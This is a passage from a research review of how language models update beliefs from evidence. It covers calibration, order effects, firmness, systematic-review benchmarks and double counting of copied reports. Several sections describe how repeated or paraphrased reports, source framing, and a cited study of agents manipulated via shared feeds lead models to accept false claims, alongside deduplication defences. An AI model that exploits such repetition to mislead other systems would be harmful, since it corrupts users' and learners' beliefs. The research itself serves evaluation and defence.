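These slopes exaggerate the overreaction of models that write their probabilities as text, because the team asked each of these questions only once. If a model's answer to the same prompt varies between 0.4 and 0.5, the difference looks like an update of nearly 2 decibans without any new evidence. Averaging repeated answers reduces this error. The slopes also leave out updates of exactly zero, which made up 68% of the best model's updates.

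A model's updates can each be too large and still mostly cancel out if they often go the wrong way. After all 16 results, Opus 5 had moved only 1.4 decibans towards the truth on average, roughly the distance from 50% to 58%. Qwen3 without reasoning had moved 4.4 decibans, further than any other model, but it also had the worst Brier score. A tester therefore needs to look at the individual updates as well as the total.

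On average, every model updated upward after supporting results, downward after opposing ones and only a little after inconclusive ones. A model could do that by counting results for and against, so a harder test is whether it gives more weight to more relevant evidence. Expert biologists had ranked the types of evidence by their relevance to each hypothesis. In the drug domain, the size of Qwen3's updates without reasoning barely followed that ranking, with a correlation of 0.07. Opus 5 gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's effect across the whole genome and too little to specific measurements. On genetic variants, all the models departed from the experts' ranking in the same way, so the ranking itself may be partly wrong.

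### Training on outcomes

Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability that the evidence supports. Examples include the Brier score and the penalty used to train language models to predict text.

The EDB-Bio team trained Qwen3 with rules of this kind and called the resulting models Ibis0. Two versions write a probability, one of them after reasoning, and the third is a classifier that outputs a number directly. The reward depended on the results of real experiments, so the models couldn't earn it just by matching what people write about genes.

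Training improved the Brier score of the version that answers without reasoning from 0.334 to 0.193 and raised its slope from 0.13 to 0.89. The classifier had the best Brier score, 0.177, but a slope of only 0.41, so good forecasts don't show that a model's updates are the right size. Random variation can't explain this overreaction, because the classifier always gives the same number for the same prompt.

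The models learned some things that were specific to the subject. When the team trained classifiers on two of the three domains and tested them on the other, the classifiers kept between 58% and 86% of the gain in calibration, but essentially none of the gain in separating true hypotheses from false ones. The team also tested a simple statistical model that used only the numerical results in the drug domain, without the names of the genes, drugs or cells. Its Brier score was 0.221, compared with 0.206 for the classifier, so it achieved about two-thirds of the classifier's improvement over a constant forecast.

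### Order and combination

Bayes' rule gives the same final probability whatever order the evidence comes in. To test whether models do too, the EDB-Bio team placed one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten results and kept the rest the same. To test whether updates add up, they also paired a supporting result with an invented opposing result of equal strength, and compared the pair's effect with the sum of the effects each had alone.

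| Model | Brier score | Extra effect of coming first (decibans) | Error in combining opposed results (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | −0.27 | 0.98 |
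| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | +1.01 | 4.16 |

The order of the evidence had little effect. Even the classifier's bias toward early evidence was modest, since one deciban is about 6 percentage points near 50%. GPT-5.6-Sol was the most consistent model on both tests, although its Brier score was worse than that of a constant forecast. Consistency is necessary for weighing evidence but not sufficient, because a model that never changed its answer would also be perfectly consistent.

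Order has mattered more in some other tasks. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) reports that models given the same observations in different orders could end up with different beliefs, while a standard statistical method always reached the same final state. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models decided over several rounds whether to convict a defendant. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of conviction fell sharply.

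A fall of that kind can show that a model is averaging the strengths of its evidence when it should be adding them. If the probability starts at 0.50, an item worth 10 decibans raises it to 0.91. A second, independent item worth 1 deciban in the same direction should raise it to 0.93. A model that averages the two strengths would move only 5.5 decibans from 0.50, so its probability would drop to 0.78. This test is easy to run, but the tester has to check that the weak item supports the hypothesis. In a real trial, a weak prosecution witness may be a sign that the prosecution has nothing better, which is evidence for the defence.

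### Equal predictions with different firmness

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Suppose someone who initially considers every bias of a coin equally likely sees k heads in n tosses. The probability of heads on the next toss is then

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

The estimated chance that a coin lands heads is 0.50 after one head in two tosses, and also after 20 heads in 40. If the next toss is heads, the first estimate rises to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. The second belief is much firmer, where *firmness* is the number of new observations a belief counts for when it is updated. On aspartame, one model might answer 50% because its training data contained almost no research, and another because its training data contained many studies that balance out. A new trial should shift the first model's answer more than the second's.

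Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured firmness in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model evidence about a coin, added the same new tosses, and calculated how much the final estimate depended on the old evidence and how much on the new. If *a* is the effect of the old proportion of heads, *S* the effect of the new proportion, and *m* the number of new tosses, the firmness is

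w = m × a/S.

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, so *w* is 64. Because the formula uses a ratio, it still works for a model whose estimates are all too close to 50%.

The team presented the old evidence in two forms: a *record*, which listed every toss, and a *summary*, which gave only the totals, such as 48 heads and 16 tails. The two contain the same information about the coin, so both should have a firmness of 64. Across the nine models, the record was worth 20 to 53 observations and the summary 9 to 151. The answer also depended on whether the question was how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses or how likely heads was on the next one:

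| Model | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

If half of the 64 tosses were heads and 12 of 16 new tosses are heads, the estimate should rise from 0.50 to 0.55. It would rise to 0.65 with a firmness of 9, but only to 0.52 with a firmness of 151. The firmness of larger models was no closer to 64 than that of smaller ones.

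Li and colleagues also compared cases in which a model's estimates from the record and from the summary were within 0.02 of each other before any new tosses were added. After the same 16 new tosses, the two estimates moved by clearly different amounts in five of the six models tested. The estimate from the summary moved more in four of those models, and the estimate from the record moved more in the fifth.

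Neither weighing nor a simple count of text explains this. A record of 64 tosses takes up much more text than one line of totals, so a model that went by the amount of text should hold the record's estimate more firmly, but some models held it less firmly. Li and colleagues propose that the models work out an answer from the prompt each time they are asked, without keeping a running count of the evidence. The smallest models held a summary's estimate about as firmly when it reported 8 tosses as when it reported 64, as if they used the proportion and mostly ignored the total.

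Reasoning largely removed the problem. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67 tosses in either form. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the mistaken count, which suggests that the written arithmetic determined the answer in this task. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 treated both forms as worth about 64 tosses, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the firmness of the record. Users can't switch off Opus 5.5's reasoning, so its result may depend on the same kind of written counting.

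Coin tosses are unusually easy evidence to weigh because each one is independent and equally informative, so a model can weigh them by counting. With medical studies, a model must also decide how much weight each one deserves and whether several reports depend on the same data.

### Conflicting evidence in words

Early work with realistic documents measured which side won, not how far the model moved. Wan and colleagues used ConflictingQA, their collection of disputed questions, to test LLaMA-2 on 2,208 web paragraphs about 238 questions. They calculated win-rates only for the 912 paragraphs that they could compare with at least five from the other side, and they ran each comparison in both orders. Win-rates can help show which features of a text influence a model, but they don't distinguish a change of 1 deciban from one of 10 or set a standard for which paragraph should have won.

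Wan and colleagues found that asking a model how convincing a paragraph is can't replace measuring the paragraph's effect. When models rated single paragraphs from 1 to 5, the ratings had little relation to the win-rates.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, came closer to testing Bayes' rule. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with accurate evidence, then altered the evidence in several ways and asked for an answer and a confidence. These are the averages for GPT-4o on 200 science questions:

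| Evidence in the prompt | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 0.730 |
| Accurate evidence | 0.986 | 0.915 |
| Accurate evidence plus conflicting versions of half its sentences | 0.977 | 0.905 |
| Conflicting sentences only | 0.875 | 0.675 |
| Evidence about a different question | 0.861 | 0.700 |

GPT-4o performed almost as well with the mixed evidence as with the accurate evidence alone. If it had averaged the statements in the prompt, the conflicting ones should have lowered its performance more. It may have distinguished the true statements because its training had covered some of the science. Irrelevant evidence lowered both confidence and accuracy, though it should have changed neither. Passages from a completely different field did less harm, so a test of distraction should include some irrelevant text on the same subject.

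The results for conflicting evidence are harder to interpret because the confidence scores refer to whatever answer the model gave. On arithmetic problems, conflicting evidence raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from 0.740 to 0.931 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. The rise in confidence looks like the opposite of a Bayesian update, but it would be expected if the evidence supported a wrong answer and the model adopted that answer. Even then, the model should have detected the bad reasoning. EDB-Bio avoids this ambiguity by keeping the hypothesis the same throughout.

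Kim and colleagues also compared stronger and weaker evidence for correct answers, such as a controlled experiment and a witness's observation. Stronger evidence raised the models' stated confidence, but not always their accuracy. Evidence that came from a less credible source or gave less detail sometimes led to more correct answers. Signs of reliability can therefore raise a model's stated confidence without helping it choose a better answer.

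### Matching systematic reviews

Systematic reviews provide a more realistic standard, because experts have already read the same studies and judged their quality. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a benchmark built from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses evidence on medical treatments. Each of its 284 questions compares two treatments on one outcome. One question is whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents strokes better than drugs do. The models received the studies behind the review's conclusion and chose from "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data".

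The team tested 24 models, and the best, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviews on 62.4% of the questions. GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Reasoning models were not consistently better, and medical fine-tuning usually made models worse. Accuracy rose with the reviewers' certainty in the evidence and fell as the studies got longer.

Models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect". They often chose a definite answer even when the reviewers thought the studies were too weak to support one. A general habit of hedging would have made them choose "uncertain effect" too often, so these models showed little sign of trained neutrality, at least in this format.

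Polzak and colleagues concluded that the models lacked scientific scepticism. The pattern remained under a second prompt, with instructions to describe each study's design and population and to grade its evidence. But the models sometimes had less information than the reviewers. The full text was available for only 114 of the 329 articles, and an abstract may not mention the flaws that led a reviewer to distrust a study. A fairer test would either use only questions where the flaws are visible in the supplied text, or add the reviewers' assessment of each study to the prompt and check whether the model uses it.

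The benchmark also recorded how many of the individual studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 was right 92.45% of the time when all of them agreed and 41.21% when none did. The model seems to go along with its sources, but the comparison is partly circular because the team decided whether a study agreed by asking DeepSeek V3 to answer the question from that study alone. If a question has only one study, the agreement label mostly reflects whether the same model got the answer right.

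DeepSeek V3 would have scored zero instead of 41.21% on those questions if it had only taken a vote among the studies, because no single study had led it to the review's answer. It may have combined results that were inconclusive on their own, as reviewers do when they pool small trials. It may also have memorized the review, since Cochrane published all the reviews before May 2024. Asking the same questions without the studies would help distinguish these explanations.

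More recent medical benchmarks use different questions and scoring methods, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the 62.4%. In *MedMeta* (2026), models wrote conclusions for 81 meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies statistically. Even when given the right studies, the best model scored 3.17 out of 5. None of the models rejected false evidence, and they worked it into coherent but false conclusions. In terms of Bayes' rule, they seem to have accounted for what the evidence would imply if true, but not for how likely it was to be true.

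*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports that models tend to prefer answers backed by better-cited studies. The models could be sensibly treating citations as a clue to quality. But the conclusions of heavily cited studies probably appear more often in the training text, because other authors describe those studies more often, so averaging the text would produce the same preference. A tester could distinguish these explanations by inventing studies that no training text contains and varying their stated citation counts and methods independently.

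### From the prompt to memory

A model that passes the tests above can weigh evidence in its prompt, which counts against the claim that language models can only average text. But passing doesn't show that the model weighed the evidence on aspartame during training. It may have learned the most common conclusion instead. This matters because most people ask a chatbot about aspartame without supplying any trials.

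*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) makes a similar distinction in discussing a 2022 result by Xie and colleagues. They showed that, under certain assumptions, a model trained only to predict text will behave as if it were applying Bayes' rule to its prompt. The model has learned from many kinds of source, and it uses the prompt to infer which kind it is probably processing. This result doesn't imply that training itself changes the model's internal settings according to Bayes' rule.

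A model's skill at using supplied evidence can also differ from its skill at recall. In *MedMeta*, models did consistently better with the studies in the prompt than from memory. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found that ten models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on knowledge of medical guidelines. In real-world laboratory scenarios, they averaged 0.770 for identifying the relevant clinical information but only 0.165 for matching it to evidence. The materials were in Chinese, and automated grading was less reliable for the use of evidence, but the gap is very large. Knowing the guidelines evidently wasn't enough for the models to connect a patient's case with the evidence behind those guidelines.

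A tester can partly bridge the gap between prompt and memory in three steps:

1. Ask the model for the probability that aspartame causes cancer, without supplying any evidence.
2. In a separate conversation, ask it to list the main studies, with their designs and results, but no overall conclusion.
3. Correct any errors in the list, put it into a new prompt, and ask for the probability again.

If the model gives 15% from memory and 40% after reading the list, its first answer probably didn't come from weighing those studies in the same way. It may have relied on other studies it left out of the list, so the tester should ask for a longer list and try again. If the two numbers agree, the model may have weighed the studies both times, or it may have recalled a familiar verdict both times and ignored the list.

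Changing the evidence helps distinguish these last two possibilities. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) examines how models respond to counterfactual medical evidence. For aspartame, the tester could reverse the result of the largest study on the list, tell the model to treat the list as accurate, and ask again. The answer should shift by several decibans if the model is weighing the list, but barely move if it is repeating a remembered verdict. Even a large shift would show only that the model uses the list when it has one, not where its answer from memory comes from.

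## Repeating a report without adding evidence

Adding copies of a report to a prompt changes the amount of text without changing the evidence, whereas adding a new trial changes both. If a prompt contains one report for a claim and one against it, adding two copies of the supporting report raises that side's share of the text from 50% to 75%. A model whose answer changes as a result is responding to the amount of text. In the ten-report example, the three reports on one side outweighed the seven on the other once the seven turned out to be copies of one report.

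The tester asks for a probability with no report in the prompt, and then with each of these:

| Reports in the prompt | If the model weighs evidence | If the model counts text |
|---|---|---|
| One report | Moves by the strength of the report | Moves |
| Three identical copies | Same as one report | Moves further |
| Three rewordings of one report | Same as one report, if their common origin is clear | Moves further |
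| Three independent reports of equal strength | Moves three times as far, in decibans | Same as three copies |
| Three copies and a note on their origin | Same as one report | Same as three copies |

Without the independent reports, a model that ignores everything after the first report would appear to have recognised the copies. Two differently worded articles from different outlets may well be independent, so a model that gives reworded copies more weight is making a mistake only if the prompt shows where they came from. The prompt should also include an opposing report, because otherwise the supporting share of the text is 100% whether there is one report or ten. A rise in the model's confidence would then show that it responds to the amount of text, but strict averaging doesn't predict such a rise.

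### Three reprints of one false claim

For *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales invented people and news outlets, so that no model could already know the answers. Four models read reports of 80 false claims about these people and answered True or False. Without a report, they accepted at most 1% of the claims. With reports, they accepted these shares:

| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 copies, one outlet | 3 rewordings | 3 copies and a note |
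|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| phi4 (14B) | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The reports came from different outlets except in the "one outlet" column. The note said that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

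The two small models clearly treated copies of a report as confirmation. Llama 3.2 changed its answer from False to True on 52 claims when it saw three copies instead of one, and never changed from True to False. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered True on nearly every claim after a single report, so copies could change few of its answers.

Copies of a report made Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to accept a claim, but limiting its answers to True or False hid most of the effect. In that format, its rise from 0.64 to 0.76 was not statistically significant. When it could also answer "Unsure", it accepted 0.11 of the claims after one report, 0.59 after three copies and 1.00 after three rewordings.

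The small models' responses don't follow a simple count of copies either. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, so it was responding to the number of outlets. Both small models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop for phi4, because phi4 still accepted 93% of the claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. Identical copies credited to Reuters, AP and BBC News persuaded phi4 and Gemini Pro less than copies from invented outlets. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three rival organisations may have seemed suspicious.

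The note made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. With the note, Gemini Pro accepted none of the false claims. That rate is too low, because three reports with the same origin should count as one, and a single report without the note had persuaded it 64% of the time. With the note, Gemini Pro also rejected every true claim about the invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story, although the note only described how many sources there were.

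The experiment included no reports whose authors had clearly gathered their information separately, so it can't show whether any of the models would have given more weight to independent reports than to copies. The models are small or more than a year old.

### Supporters and repetitions

The experiments in *Whose Facts Win?* did include an opposing report. Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of a fictional person. With one table on each side, most models preferred a government agency or a newspaper to a private person or a social media user. The team then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how far the models' preference moved on average:

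| Change to the social media side | Average movement in points |
|---|---|
| A second user posts the same table, printed separately | 33.9 |
| The same user's table appears twice | 30.0 |
| A second user's name appears above the single table | 6.2 |

A second user adds at least some evidence, and that evidence is the same whether the table appears once or twice. When the table appeared once, the second user moved the models by only 6 points. Printing the table twice, with no new supporter, moved them by 30 points, enough to make every model prefer the social media claim to the government's. This is very close to what we would expect if the models counted text. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The models had to pick an answer without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to models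 that reason.

The way a system divides its documents can have a similar effect. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) found that splitting the same content into more records added 10 to 33 percentage points of support. Wrongly merging records removed 9 to 32 points. A retrieval system that cuts one long review into five passages could therefore give it more influence than a shorter review of the same quality.

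Other models do much better when the prompt explains where each report came from. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) uses 500 scenarios in which messengers pass on records made by original observers. Both Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 responded far more to additional observers than to additional messages. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choice of answer by 2.0 points, and having a second messenger pass on the same record changed it by 5.7. When the second messenger instead carried a separate observer's record, the choice changed by a further 58.7 points, compared with 75.0 for GPT-5.4.

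The result doesn't hold for every arrangement of the evidence, even within one model. GPT-6 Sol changed by 42.3 points in the same comparison, but by only 0.7 in another set of scenarios that also varied the observers' track records and the quality of their evidence. Testers should therefore try several arrangements before concluding that a model ignores or accounts for whether its sources are independent.

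### Paraphrases and separate web pages

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) uses real reports instead of invented ones. Its dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 disputed questions, such as "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?", and 15,058 documents from Google searches. Four models read all the documents on each question, about nine on average, and agreed with the majority of the documents 68% to 73% of the time.

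The documents changed only 10% to 22% of the models' answers, so agreement with the majority is weaker evidence of vote counting than it seems. Most of Llama 3.1 70B's agreement came from answers it already gave without the documents. It agreed with the majority on 69% of the questions and changed 12% of its answers, so it must have agreed on at least 57% before it was given any documents.

Naphade's best-known claim is that paraphrases of one document can persuade a model more than several distinct documents. On a sample of 200 questions, the models read more and more documents that opposed their original answer, up to ten. The paper reports how many answers changed and, for the answers that did change, how many documents it took on average:

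| Model | Answers changed by distinct documents | Documents needed | Answers changed by paraphrases | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers than distinct documents did in every model, but each change took more documents on average. Both results may come from the paraphrase series being longer. GroupQA has only about 4.6 documents per side for each question, so the distinct documents would often have run out while the paraphrases continued. A longer series gives a model more chances to change its answer, and late changes raise the average number of documents needed. The results for Llama fit this explanation, since distinct documents changed more answers when there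 were only one or two, and paraphrases changed more in longer series.

The experiment shows that repetition can change answers, but not that it persuades more than new evidence does. Testing that would require equal numbers of paraphrases and distinct pages, such as three of each. The pages should also be independent. Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy from another outlet, and some of GroupQA's distinct pages may share an origin too.

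Repetition had less effect when the prompt already contained a document on each side. Distinct documents then influenced Llama more than paraphrases did, though paraphrases sometimes still had more influence on smaller models. Llama was also 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the document supporting it came first.

Naphade also reports that larger models respond less to evidence. Across ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the average change in probability falls by about a third from the smallest model to the largest, but it explains less than half of the variation. A separate figure, an average change of only 0.0074 for Llama 3.1 70B, is harder to trust. It is supposed to be the average size of the changes, regardless of direction, but it nearly equals the change in the average probability of "Yes", in which increases and decreases cancel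 out. The fitted curve gives about 0.12 for a model of that size.

GroupQA also tested whether a model can identify which document influenced it most. For 200 questions, Naphade removed each document in turn to find the one whose absence changed Llama's probability the most. When asked to name that document, Llama was right 26% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing among nine documents. Repetition may explain some of the errors, because when several documents make the same argument, removing any one of them changes very little, and tiny differences determine which ranks first. Even so, a tester who wants to know whether copies influenced a model's answer should remove them and repeat the question, rather than ask the model what influenced it.

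### Recognising a shared source without using it

A model can identify two reports as coming from the same study and still count one as independent confirmation of the other. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical publications. STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, produced a main report and a later analysis, and ARISE was a separate trial of the same drug. When GPT-5.5 was given the main STRIVE report and asked which of the other two papers came from an independent trial, it correctly chose ARISE all ten times. In separate conversations, it read the two STRIVE papers together and marked the later one as independent confirmation all five times.

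The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a kidney drug. The repeated calls used the same text, so these count as only three cases. In two further cases, telling GPT-5.5 to group the papers by trial reduced the mistake from four times in five to none, and it still gave credit to the independent trial.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap with track records. In 99.5% of cases, Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified which of two observers had been right more often, but swapping their records had no effect on which one's report it accepted. In GPT-6 Sol, the same swap reversed every choice. Restating the facts about the sources just before the question raised the effect of the swap in Qwen3.5-27B from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising those facts by source did not increase the effect further, but adding a rule on how to weigh them raised it to 64.4 points.

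Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found the gap even in logic problems, where models could check the answer themselves. Models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when it was presented as outside information. Asking a model "Are these reports independent?" therefore does not test whether it takes their independence into account when it answers the main question.

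Models that agree may also share one source. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed often accepted a rumour. Acceptance stayed above 50% both after a majority vote and after review by a judge with access to the original material. Polling five chatbots about aspartame has the same weakness if all five read the same pages.

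People make this mistake too. In laboratory experiments, Enke and Zimmermann found that many people count the same information twice when reports are correlated, a bias known as *correlation neglect*. Drawing attention to the underlying sources reduced the bias considerably, much as restating the facts did in Qwen. Yousif, Aboody and Keil describe an "illusion of consensus", in which people fail to distinguish several sources that agree from one source that others repeat. These findings don't show that people can't weigh evidence. Similarly, a model that changes its answer when a report is repeated misjudges how much evidence there is, but it may still respond sensibly to the strength of a single trial.

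### What a further report from one source is worth

An editor's decision to reprint a report can add some evidence, and so can a second article from the same press conference, though that article adds less than one based on a different source.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built an artificial setting in which one can calculate the amount exactly. A statement is true or false. Two sources each receive a value that is correct with probability *a*, and each source issues three reports. Every report has a probability *e* of getting its source's value wrong. A single report is therefore correct with probability

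r = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

The team kept *r* at 0.65 and varied where the errors come from. With *a* = 1 and *e* = 0.35, the sources are always right and errors arise separately in each report, so the reports are independent. With *a* = 0.65 and *e* = 0, all errors come from the source, so its three reports are copies. The *dependence* δ is the correlation between whether two reports from one source are correct. It is 0 for independent reports and 1 for copies.

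If all three reports from a source support the statement, their joint Bayes factor is

[a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³] / [(1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³].

At δ = 0.3, *a* is 0.749 and *e* is 0.199, so the factor is 2.87. A single report has a factor of 1.86, as in the ten-report example. Dividing the logarithm of 2.87 by the logarithm of 1.86 gives 1.70, so the three reports together provide as much evidence as 1.70 independent ones.

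| Dependence δ | Worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Decibans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 4.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.7 |

More reports from the same source would add very little. At δ = 0.3, even a hundred agreeing reports would be worth less than 1.77 independent ones, because they can only reveal the source's value, and the source is wrong a quarter of the time. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) found in a simulation that confusing the number of reports with the number of original sources can produce large calibration errors, even in a very simple setting.

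The prompts gave the models all the probabilities and showed which reports shared a source, so every prompt had one correct posterior. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of it on all but one or two of 2,976 prompts. They weighed dependent evidence almost perfectly, at least when given every number they needed.

Other models counted copies as new evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted three identical reports as 2.9 independent ones, Qwen2.5-32B as 3.4 and Gemma 3 27B as 5.5. GPT-6 Luna often repeated the prior instead. The comparison partly reflects reasoning, since Opus and Sol reasoned before answering while Haiku and Luna had reasoning switched off.

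### When counting each source once does harm

To prevent double counting, Shao and colleagues added an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. Opus and Sol followed it exactly, but their answers got worse whenever the reports were not copies.

Suppose the prior is 0.50 and all six reports support the statement. If the reports are independent, the odds are (0.65/0.35)⁶ = 41 to 1, and the posterior is 0.98. Counting each source once, as instructed, leaves two reports, which give odds of 3.4 to 1 and a posterior of 0.78. This discards four useful reports because they share a source with another one, even though their errors are independent.

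When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol matched the rule's output on all 744 prompts, and their expected Brier scores worsened by 0.044, a large loss given that even perfect answers would have scored 0.133. The loss shrank as the reports became more dependent and disappeared for exact copies, where the rule gives the correct posterior. Haiku, which overcounted to begin with, worsened by 0.030 when the reports were independent and improved by 0.030 when they were copies.

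GPT-6 Luna matched the rule on only 165 of the 744 prompts with independent reports, yet its score improved by 0.014. In 164 of those 165 cases, the rule gave the prior as its answer. On the other prompts, the instruction seems to have moved Luna's answers away from the prior and, on average, towards the correct answer. How well a model follows an instruction about evidence is therefore a poor measure of how well it weighs the evidence.

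A note without numbers worked better for the strong models. It told the model that copies and rewordings add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that it should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. Opus and Sol stayed almost exactly right with this note. Shao and colleagues also cite *Copies or Sources?* (Gao and colleagues, October 2026), in which statements about sources slightly weakened the effect of documents that were actually distinct, by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, or about half a deciban at most.

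Outside such experiments, nobody knows the exact dependence, δ. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words, Opus matched the full-information posterior on 319 of 998 prompts and Sol on 435. Both models had matched it on all 998 when they were given δ. Even without δ, they gave less weight to agreeing reports when the dependence was higher. A tester who writes a provenance note should describe how the reports arose and leave the model to weigh them.

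### Diminishing returns that have nothing to do with copying

If the third copy of a report moves a model less than the first did, the model may seem to be discounting repetition. Kawada and Kellis give a reason for doubt. In more than ten million trials with twelve models, they compared each model's answers before and after it received outside information. Their results fit a formula in which

final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + effect of the new information.

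Bayes' rule requires *w* = 1. On arithmetic problems, the measured values were between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave too little weight to their prior odds when they received new information. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90, and a report favors the only alternative by a Bayes factor of 4. The odds should fall from 9 to 2.25, a probability of 0.69. With *w* = 0.5, the prior odds count as 3 instead of 9, so the odds fall to 3/4, a probability of 0.43, and the model now favors the wrong answer. This helps explain why the same information can improve a weak model and harm a strong one, which starts with more right answers that it can lose.

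Kawada and Kellis also found that repeated information had less effect in total than the sum of its separate effects, as their theory predicts. If *w* is 0.5 at every step and each report adds 6 decibans, a model that starts at even odds moves to 6 decibans after one report, 9 after two and 10.5 after three, and it never passes 12. Independent reports would move the model by the same amounts, although three of them should take it to 18. A tester can therefore conclude that a model discounts copies only if their effect shrinks more than that of independent reports.

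### Removing copies before the model reads them

Notes didn't help the small models, so Metales and colleagues changed the evidence itself. They simulated a *continual learner*, a model that keeps training on claims from the news. Reports arrived over 30 days, and a second model, the judge, decided which claims the learner should train on. Each lie came from one source and appeared in ten more copies.

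Accepting every claim with three reports was the worst rule. It accepted all the copied lies but only a quarter of the true claims, because most true claims had fewer reports. As the judge, phi4 accepted 57% of the copied lies when given all the reports, and 33% when given one report from each group of detected copies. Across four judges, using one report per group reduced the share of copied lies accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and reduced the share of true claims accepted by at most 4.2 points on average.

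The copies did harm mainly by making the judge more likely to accept the claims. When the learner trained on everything, it absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people with every copy included and 83% with each claim included only once. The number of documents mattered a great deal in synthetic-document training, but that training used thousands of documents per claim.

Software that compares wording found none of the copies that a language model had rewritten. The team therefore measured what share of the names, dates and numbers in a later article were missing from the earlier one, and treated the later article as a copy if fewer than 40% were new. This caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. On real news articles with inserted claims, it cut the share of reworded lies that phi4 accepted from 67% to 14%, or to 34% when the rewriter also invented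 details.

The method is much worse at detecting shared sources in ordinary journalism. It detected only 17% of cases in which reporters had worked from the same agency story or press release, because the reporters usually added names and figures of their own. Such articles may contain some new evidence, so deleting them would repeat the error of counting each source once. Removing copies also reduced Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims by about 10 points, since repetition had made it more likely to accept those too. The method did not address cases where two outlets agreed to publish the same lie in their own words.

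## Ruling out trained neutrality and agreement with the user

A model can respond to evidence without showing it in its prose. If a tester adds a strong trial to the prompt and the model still writes that research is mixed, it may have ignored the trial, or its probability may have moved by 6 decibans while a trained habit of balance kept the wording the same. A tester can also mistake agreement with the user for a response to evidence, because a model that changes its answer when a user presents a study may be responding to the study or to the user's apparent belief in it.

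### How developers train models to be balanced

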